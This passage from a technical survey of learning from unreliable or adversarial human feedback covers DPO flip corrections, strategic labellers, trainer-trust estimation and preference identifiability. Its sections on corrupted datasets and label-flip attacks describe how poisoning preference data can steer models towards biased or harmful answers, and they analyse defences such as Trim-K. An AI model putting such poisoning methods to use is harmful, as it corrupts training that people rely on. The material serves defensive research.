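Ray Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing ε by testing several values on held-out data. They tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, whose true flip rate is unknown, and 0.1 gave the best results. But they measured how often the policy ranked the preferred answer first, and in theory a wrong ε doesn't change the ranking, so the test gives only weak evidence about the true flip rate.

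With ε set to 0.1 and no artificial flips, the corrected loss still did somewhat better than ordinary DPO on this dataset. Another language model judged each model's answers against the dataset's preferred answers. For Llama 2 7B, the corrected loss raised the starting model's win rate by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for the conservative loss.

### Flips that depend on the comparison

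Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for learning simulated robot tasks from comparisons, reflects this by including several kinds of artificial teacher. Its mistaken teacher reverses a fixed share of labels, as the corrected loss assumes. Its myopic teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip, and its indifferent teacher calls two clips equal when their rewards are close.

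A myopic teacher's flip rate depends on which clips are being compared. Suppose one clip earns 3 and then 1, and another earns 1 and then 2. The first is better, with a total of 4 against 3. A teacher who counts the first move at only 40% of its value scores the clips 2.2 and 2.4, and so tends to prefer the worse one whenever this pair comes up. The same teacher is reliable on clips whose rewards arrive evenly. A correction that uses the average flip rate strengthens both the right and the wrong preferences without reversing the wrong ones.

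One line of later work looks for suspicious labels during training. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that the network still finds surprising after some training is more likely to be false. Xu and colleagues build on the same tendency, but estimate a separate flip probability ε<sub>x</sub> for each comparison x. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

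$$-\log\bigl((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\bigr)$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing that label after a possible flip. The method estimates ε<sub>x</sub> from the lengths of the two answers, how improbable the model finds them, and how far apart their current scores are. After a warm-up phase for the flip model, training alternates between it and the language model.

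The two corrections treat surprising labels in opposite ways. Suppose the flip probability is 0.1 and the model gives the recorded label only a 1% chance. Ordinary DPO adjusts the policy with a weight of 0.99. The corrected loss of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues raises this to 1.12, while flipping-aware DPO lowers it to 0.07, in effect treating the label as a probable mistake. If ε<sub>x</sub> is 0.5, flipping-aware DPO ignores the comparison, and above 0.5 it trains on the opposite label.

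This keeps wrong labels from damaging a good model, but it can also keep correct labels from improving a bad one. The labels alone don't show which is happening, because replacing ε<sub>x</sub> with 1 − ε<sub>x</sub> and p with 1 − p leaves the loss unchanged. As in the two-world argument, an honest trainer and a consistently dishonest one with opposite tastes produce the same data. Xu and colleagues' guarantee therefore assumes that the estimated flip probabilities are accurate.

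The features they chose also prevent the flip model from learning some familiar biases. The features include the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference, but not which answer is longer. The model can therefore learn that labellers make more mistakes on long answers, but not that they favour the longer of two answers, because that bias causes errors only when the longer one is worse.

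*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes wrongly ordered pairs from low-quality answers. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on even the hardest of many datasets that resemble the observed one.

### A corrupted share of the dataset

Several research groups have shown that people who plant false comparisons in a dataset can steer a model towards biased or harmful answers. Collecting more data does not help if the share of false labels stays the same. Suppose 520 of 1,000 honest labels favour the short corridor. An adversary who reverses 21 of them, or 2.1%, gives the long corridor the majority. If 5,200 of 10,000 labels favour the short corridor, reversing 2.1% of the total, or 210, has the same effect.

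*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies an adversary who reads the whole dataset and then rewrites up to a share ε of it. The adversary can change both the behaviour shown in a comparison and its label. The harm depends on how well the uncorrupted data cover the possible behaviours.

As in online learning, rarely compared options are the most vulnerable to wrong labels. If only 100 of 10,000 comparisons involve the mail room, an adversary who can change 1% of the labels can change all 100.

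Nika and colleagues study a setting where several agents act at once, each with its own reward. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. They measure loss by adding up how much each agent could still gain this way, under its true reward. If the uncorrupted data cover every feature, the part of this loss due to corruption grows almost in proportion to ε. It is also inversely proportional to the coverage of the least-covered feature, so an attack on 1% of the data can still be serious when some feature hardly varies.

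If the data cover only one equilibrium and each agent's possible departures from it, the bound grows with √ε instead. Ignoring constants, 1% corruption then gives a bound of 0.1 on the loss rather than 0.01, and halving that bound requires cutting corruption to a quarter of its level.

Nika and colleagues report that Mandal and colleagues had earlier also reached a bound of order √ε for a single agent under limited coverage. A simpler method from Mandal and colleagues had a bound of order ε<sup>1/4</sup>, which is 0.32 at 1% corruption. With several agents, the methods that find a Nash equilibrium take too long to run. Nika and colleagues keep the √ε rate in a faster algorithm by accepting a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their random choices.

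### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, defend DPO against an adversary who reverses at most K of N labels. Their analysis covers policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features. Let v be the difference between the features of the recorded winner and loser, z the model's log-odds for that label, and λ the strength of DPO's penalty. The comparison contributes −λ(1 − σ(z))v to the gradient, the vector that determines how training changes the weights. Reversing the label changes this contribution to λσ(z)v, a difference of λv whatever the current weights are.

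The defender can therefore calculate before training how much flipping each label would matter, without knowing which labels have flipped. The Trim-K method drops the K comparisons with the longest λv and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and K is 100. Flipping any of the top 100 shifts the total gradient by 2, and flipping any other shifts it by 0.5. Without a defence, the adversary can move the average gradient by 100 × 2/10,000 = 0.02. Trimming reduces this to about 0.005. But removing 100 honest comparisons also changes the gradient, by up to 0.025 according to the paper's formula, so the guaranteed limit on the total shift is 0.03.

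The guarantee calculated from the scores alone is thus weaker than the one for doing nothing, and comparing the formulas shows that it can never be stronger. Trimming helps when the removed comparisons resemble the rest, because removing them then changes little. Yang and colleagues warn that their theorem does not rank the methods.

The test used 160,000 comparisons of answers from Reddit, with 30% of the labels reversed. The policy scored ready-made text embeddings and was not a language model. When the adversary flipped the comparisons with the highest scores, the KL divergence from a policy trained on clean labels was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer method and 0.018 for Trim-K (lower is better). But Trim-K removes exactly those comparisons, so the test suits it unusually well.

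Trimming helped much less against an adversary with a particular target policy. A penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values gave a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it to 0.118. In other tests with fewer flips, the defence sometimes reduced accuracy more than the attack did.

The defender also has to know an upper limit, K, on the number of flipped labels. If K is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is too large, the learner throws away good data. The guarantee only keeps the policy close to what DPO would have learned from honest labels, so it doesn't correct errors that DPO would still make because of a small policy class or a mixed population.

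### Labellers who want a different result

A labeller may also give false answers without wanting to damage the system. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to get a final policy that suits them better.

Suppose two people share the delivery robot. One cares only about speed and the other only about quiet. The first route scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on speed and 0 on quiet. If both people answer honestly, the first route has the higher total, 1 against 0.75. But if the person who likes speed also pretends to dislike quiet, the first route seems to be worth 0 to that person, and its total falls to 0.5. The second route's total stays at 0.75, so the robot takes it. The liar gains 0.25 and the other person loses 0.5.

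This example uses a method that maximises average utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can also manipulate a method that maximises the utility of the worst-off labeller. For the first method, they construct a case in which one strategic labeller reduces average utility to almost nothing, however many others are honest, by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about.

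A method is strategyproof if no labeller can gain by answering dishonestly, whatever the others do. Without further assumptions, every strategyproof method with k labellers has a worst case in which it achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility, so with ten labellers it may achieve only a tenth, however much data it has.

The proof treats the labellers as voters and uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The fixed voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and the two options may be nearly worthless to everybody.

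Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the policy can set each feature independently, so the robot could be fast and quiet, slow and quiet, or any other combination. They estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median for each feature. Suppose five people give speed the weights −1, 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 2. The median is 0.2. The last person can't raise it, even by claiming a weight of 100, but could lower it by claiming to dislike speed.

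Honesty is only approximately the best strategy here, because the method estimates the weights from a limited number of comparisons. The most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons per labeller. This guarantee needs data that cover every policy, since a lie could push the robot towards any of them. Data that cover the best policy are enough to guarantee good performance when everyone is honest.

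The loss in average utility is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\,\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

up to logarithms, where d is the number of features, n the number of comparisons per labeller, and κ a number that is larger when coverage of the best policy is worse. With four features and 100 labellers, the first term is 0.2. Ignoring constants and taking κ as 1, the second term falls to 0.2 only after a million comparisons from each labeller. The bound is an upper limit, so the method may need far fewer.

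The first term shrinks as labellers join only if the median taste approaches the average taste, which does not happen in a lopsided population. When 70% of people mildly favour a feature and 30% strongly dislike it, following the median means favouring the feature even though this lowers average utility, as pooling comparisons did. A rule that gave more influence to strong preferences would avoid this mistake, but it would also reward labellers for exaggerating.

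## Can a learner work out how far to trust its trainer?

Many of the remedies so far need a number that describes the trainer. Advise needs the consistency p, the corrected DPO loss needs the flip rate, and RCDB needs a limit on the number of false answers. A learner could try to estimate such a number as it learns. This can work if the learner has something to compare the feedback with. Otherwise it needs a further assumption about the trainer, however much feedback it collects.

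### Comparing feedback with results

In 2020, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, proposed an algorithm called REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources). It assumes that the environment gives a correct reward, and it uses that reward to revise the trainer's feedback before a method such as Advise or TAMER learns from it. REPaIR works as follows:

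1. During an episode, it records each state, the action taken there and the feedback.
2. At the end, it adds up the environment's reward. For each recorded combination, it stores the highest total from any episode that contained it.
3. It rescales these stored totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. This is its trust in positive feedback. Its trust in negative feedback is 1 minus this value.
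4. It keeps feedback whose trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses feedback whose trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards the rest.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for docking and loses 1 per move, so a trip by the short corridor totals 8 and one by the long corridor 6. Its best trip that included a turn into a storeroom totalled −10. Trust in praise is 1 for the short corridor, 0.89 for the long one and 0 for the storeroom. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, which the researchers used for one version of TAMER, the robot reverses praise for the storeroom and criticism of the short corridor. But it keeps praise for the long corridor and discards criticism of it, although the criticism is right. REPaIR detects disastrous advice more easily than mediocre advice. It also cannot assess feedback until the robot has seen both good and bad results.

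In the simulated task, an agent had to put four objects into one bin and two into another. The trainer, a program, gave correct feedback in some states and incorrect feedback in the others. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran each learning method with ten settings for how much to trust the trainer, and compared the results with those from a single setting plus REPaIR. The table shows how many of the ten settings did significantly worse or better than the version with REPaIR.

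| States with correct feedback | Advise: worse / better than with REPaIR | TAMER version: worse / better than with REPaIR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 |

REPaIR is therefore useful mainly when the trainer's quality is unknown. A well-chosen fixed setting often did better with a good trainer, and the learner could have ignored feedback from a bad one. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report an advantage over ordinary Q-learning, which uses no feedback, only when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or 80% for this version of TAMER. They also had to choose the two thresholds for each learning method and task.

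They then tested REPaIR with Advise on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup. A camera system, rather than a person, gave positive feedback for movements towards the cup, and the arm completely blocked its view in a quarter of positions. The total reward over 40 episodes averaged about 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with high fixed trust and 1,027 with low fixed trust. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44).

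### One trainer, different levels of trust

REPaIR evaluates feedback separately for each state and action because a trainer's errors often have a pattern. Someone who doesn't know how far a robot arm can bend may give bad feedback near its limits and good feedback everywhere else.

A single trust value cannot capture how a trainer's accuracy varies between states. Suppose a trainer is right 95% of the time at nine junctions and 5% of the time at a tenth, which averages 86%. If Advise uses p = 0.86 everywhere, ten labels on the correct move at the tenth junction will typically produce odds of more than ten million to one against that move. With a separate estimate for that junction, the learner would reverse the labels. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2026) notes the same limitation in models that give each annotator one reliability number for all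 contexts. However, separate estimates require evidence about the trainer in every state.

Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), applied the idea to trainers who recommend actions. Their learner gives each recommendation three scores between 0 and 1 and uses the lowest as its trust:

- *Consistency* depends on how often the trainer's last ten recommendations in that state named the same action. Five out of ten scores 0, eight scores 0.6 and ten scores 1.
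- *Retrospective optimality* is REPaIR's rescaled total.
- *Behavioural cues* are response time and facial movement, on the theory that people hesitate when they are unsure.

If the scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, the learner rejects the recommendation at least 40% of the time and follows its own policy. It also becomes more confident in its own policy over time in every state, so the trainer eventually stops influencing it, as in PIES.

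In a small gridworld, a simulated trainer gave good advice in every state except one. Using the consistency and retrospective optimality scores, the learner converged faster than it did without advice when the bad advice varied, but more slowly when the bad advice was always the same. Consistency could not detect this repeated error, and retrospective optimality did not detect it soon enough. Adding simulated behavioural cues solved the problem when the cues were right 95% of the time, but not when they missed half of the bad advice.

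Real people can also be confidently wrong. Scherf and colleagues had 28 participants advise a robot sorting objects by weight. In one experiment, the objects and boxes had matching colours, and nobody told the participants that weight mattered. They mostly gave good advice on when to move and grasp, but were wrong more often about which box to use. A learner trained on recordings of this advice did better with state-dependent trust, based on consistency and retrospective optimality, than with trust that simply declined over time.

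Behavioural cues would have been misleading here. Before getting any feedback on the sorting, participants chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds versus 1.81). Response time was more useful in another experiment, where participants knew that weight mattered but were unfamiliar with some objects. They took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for those objects and 1.27 seconds to give advice unrelated to sorting. Facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

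### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Without a trustworthy reward, the learner has to infer both what a person wants and how the person errs. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the learner cannot separate the two from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what the person does in every situation. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, the rule that turns a reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases.

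Suppose the person always takes the short corridor. At least three explanations fit:

| Planner | Value of short corridor | Value of long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest value | 9 | 7.29 |
| Picks the lowest value | −9 | −7.29 |
| Takes the short corridor whatever the values are | 0 | 0 |

The first two planners make the same choices in every building, because maximising R and minimising −R are the same calculation, so watching the person in other buildings cannot show which planner is the right one. But a robot that competently maximised −R for the person would take the long corridor every time. In general, a planner that ignores its reward can explain any behaviour, so every reward is consistent with what the person does. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on corrupted rewards then implies that, whatever policy the robot follows, its regret will be at least half the worst possible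 under at least one of these rewards.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Adding two minus signs to the program for the true explanation turns it into the program for the opposite explanation, so the two programs are nearly the same length.

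Other wrong explanations are probably simpler than the truth. In one, the person values each action they take at 1 and every other action at 0, and picks the action with the highest value. This explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour, and a robot that relied on it would help the person repeat every mistake. The true explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, it would have to account for how irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay for goods, an effect that seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

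This last part of the argument is less secure, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the true explanation is more complex than its simplest rivals. The problem of the two minus signs remains even if this part fails.

People can still judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. The Boltzmann model contains such an assumption because it requires β to be positive, which rules out someone who tends to choose what they like least.

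### Learning the bias from examples

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much a learner has to assume. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn any systematic bias from data. They assumed that the person plans the same way across similar tasks. This still leaves the sign of the reward undetermined, so they tried two further assumptions to settle it.

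In one version, the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. It fits the planner to 7,000 of these and then infers the reward in 1,000 others. In the other, it knows no rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal. The planner network first learns to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and training then adjusts it and the inferred rewards together.

The demonstrators were 12 simulated agents in gridworlds. Some were short-sighted or misjudged risks, and half also chose their moves with some randomness. The first two columns of results show how much of the available reward the learner obtained by optimising the reward it had inferred. The last column shows how often the inferred planner and reward predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves after the walls changed.

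| Model of the demonstrator | Reward, average of 12 demonstrators | Reward, optimal demonstrator | Moves predicted, optimal demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67% | 87% | 61% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 80% | 74% | 60% |
| Network, learns from tasks with known rewards | 90% | 87% | 62% |
| Network, starts from optimal planning and then adapts | 86% | 89% | 64% |
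| Network, no starting assumption | 3% | 3% | 72% |
| Exact calculation, assumes near-optimal choices | 72% | 98% | 26% |

A learner that learned the trainer's bias did better than one that assumed a fixed model of the trainer, as long as it made one of the two extra assumptions. Without either assumption, the reward it inferred was almost useless.

Shah and colleagues are nevertheless cautious, because the network is only an approximate planner. An exact calculation obtained 98% of the reward with an optimal demonstrator and beat both learned planners on every biased demonstrator without random noise. They conclude that the loss from approximation is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more favourable to learning, because the exact calculation obtained only 9% of the reward with some noisy demonstrators, which is why its average is lower.

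Each experiment used 8,000 demonstrations, none of them from real people. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would violate the assumption that both versions share.

### What a check of fit can find

A learner can test its feedback model by comparing the model's predictions with feedback it has not trained on. Some violations are easy to find this way. If Advise assumes p = 0.9, then about 90 or about 10 out of 100 labels on an action should be "right". A count of 60 would be at least ten standard deviations from either number.

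Data can also contradict the Bradley–Terry model. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the real figure is 60%, no set of scores fits all three percentages. Comparing a trainer's early and late labels for the same action can reveal that the trainer is giving less praise over time or getting tired.

A consistent bias can pass every such check. Suppose a trainer likes the long corridor because the camera covers it better, and calls it "right" 90% of the time. The model predicts the same feedback from a trainer whose goal is the long corridor, so the check finds no misfit. A check of fit can reveal an error only if the feedback matches no goal that the model allows. A more flexible model fits more kinds of feedback, so the check misses more errors.

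The gridworld results show that a method can predict a demonstrator's moves well and still infer a poor reward. The network with no starting assumption predicted the optimal demonstrator's moves best but inferred an almost useless reward, while the exact calculation predicted them worst and inferred the best reward. Part of the exact calculation's low prediction score may be harmless, because several moves are often equally good and it may have picked a different one from the demonstrator.

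### Ways to break the tie

Something other than the trainer's own feedback has to settle which explanation is right. Each of the usual options has a cost.

| Extra information | Cost |
|---|---|
| An independent reward | Someone has to specify it correctly, and the learner has to experience good and bad results first |
| A few verified answers | Someone has to know the right answers, including in the situations where the trainer errs |
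| Several trainers with independent errors | More labels, and mistakes that the trainers share stay hidden |
| Knowledge that trainers are right more often than not | No extra data, but the feedback cannot confirm it, and the result is backwards if it is false |

A few verified answers can distinguish a mostly reliable trainer from a mostly unreliable one. If a trainer is right 80% of the time, there is a 94% chance that most of five verified answers will be correct. Estimating that 80% rate to within five percentage points takes about 250 verified answers. If reliability varies between states, the learner needs verified answers in each state.

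With several trainers, the learner can use how often they agree. Suppose trainers 1 and 2 give the same answer in 82% of comparisons, and each agrees with trainer 3 in 74%. If trainer i is right with probability p<sub>i</sub> and the errors are independent, then

$$2 \times \text{agreement}_{ij} - 1 = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Three trainers give three such equations, which have exactly two solutions. The trainers are right either 90%, 90% and 80% of the time or 10%, 10% and 20% of the time. The learner can therefore work out from their agreement how informative each trainer is, but it still has to assume that most are right. If the three share a bias, they agree more often and the estimate overstates their reliability.

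### Estimating reliability during training

Recent methods build this kind of estimate into the training itself. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each trainer k a trust value α<sub>k</sub>, which may be negative, and learn it together with a shared reward R. The probability that trainer k prefers A to B is

$$\sigma\bigl(\alpha_k\,(R(A)-R(B))\bigr)$$

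where σ is the logistic curve. A reliable trainer should end up with a positive α, a random one with a value near 0, and a hostile one with a negative value, so that the learner reverses their answers. But changing the sign of R and of every α leaves all the probabilities the same, which is the problem of the two minus signs again.

Hosseini and colleagues deal with it by starting with equal trust in every trainer and a reward of zero for everything. The first training step then follows the majority, and later steps reinforce that direction. They tested the method with ten simulated trainers in every possible mix of reliable, random and hostile. The learner found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable trainers outnumbered hostile ones. When hostile trainers were in the majority, it learned the reverse of the true reward.

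The learner's success depended heavily on the reward values it started with. With three reliable trainers and one hostile one, it was right in all 200 runs, but when the reward started with large random values, it was right in only 36% of runs. In simulated control tasks where most trainers were reliable, the method learned good policies, while training that gave every trainer equal weight failed.

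Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate the reliability of people who label answers from language models. Their method uses the current estimate of each annotator's error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be better, uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and then repeats both steps.

The inferred preference can differ from the majority's. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time prefers answer A, and two who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. Leaving out ties, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)² = 4 to 1. DPO then trains on the inferred preferences and gives less weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree.

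On a dataset with 227 annotators, this raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 from 43.7% to 46.6% on one test of difficult questions. Qwen2.5 7B's win rate on the same test fell slightly, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Llama's gain depended on estimating reliability, because reweighting without it gave 42.5%. But the method also drops comparisons that it classifies as ties, and these rose from 12% to 29% of the data. Simply removing the comparisons that annotators were least sure about gave 45.2%, about half of the gain.

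The estimates also require enough labels from each person. Huang and colleagues found that most annotators with very low scores had labelled only a few comparisons, which made the scores weak evidence of their ability. A second dataset did not identify its annotators, so the researchers used each label's position in the list as a substitute.

Both methods assume there is one true preference, so they can mistake an unusual taste for unreliability. Suppose 70% of trainers like long answers and 30% dislike them, and everyone answers honestly. A method that estimates error rates would treat the 30% as poor annotators. A method with signed trust values could even reverse their answers, so that each judgment against a long answer would count in its favor.
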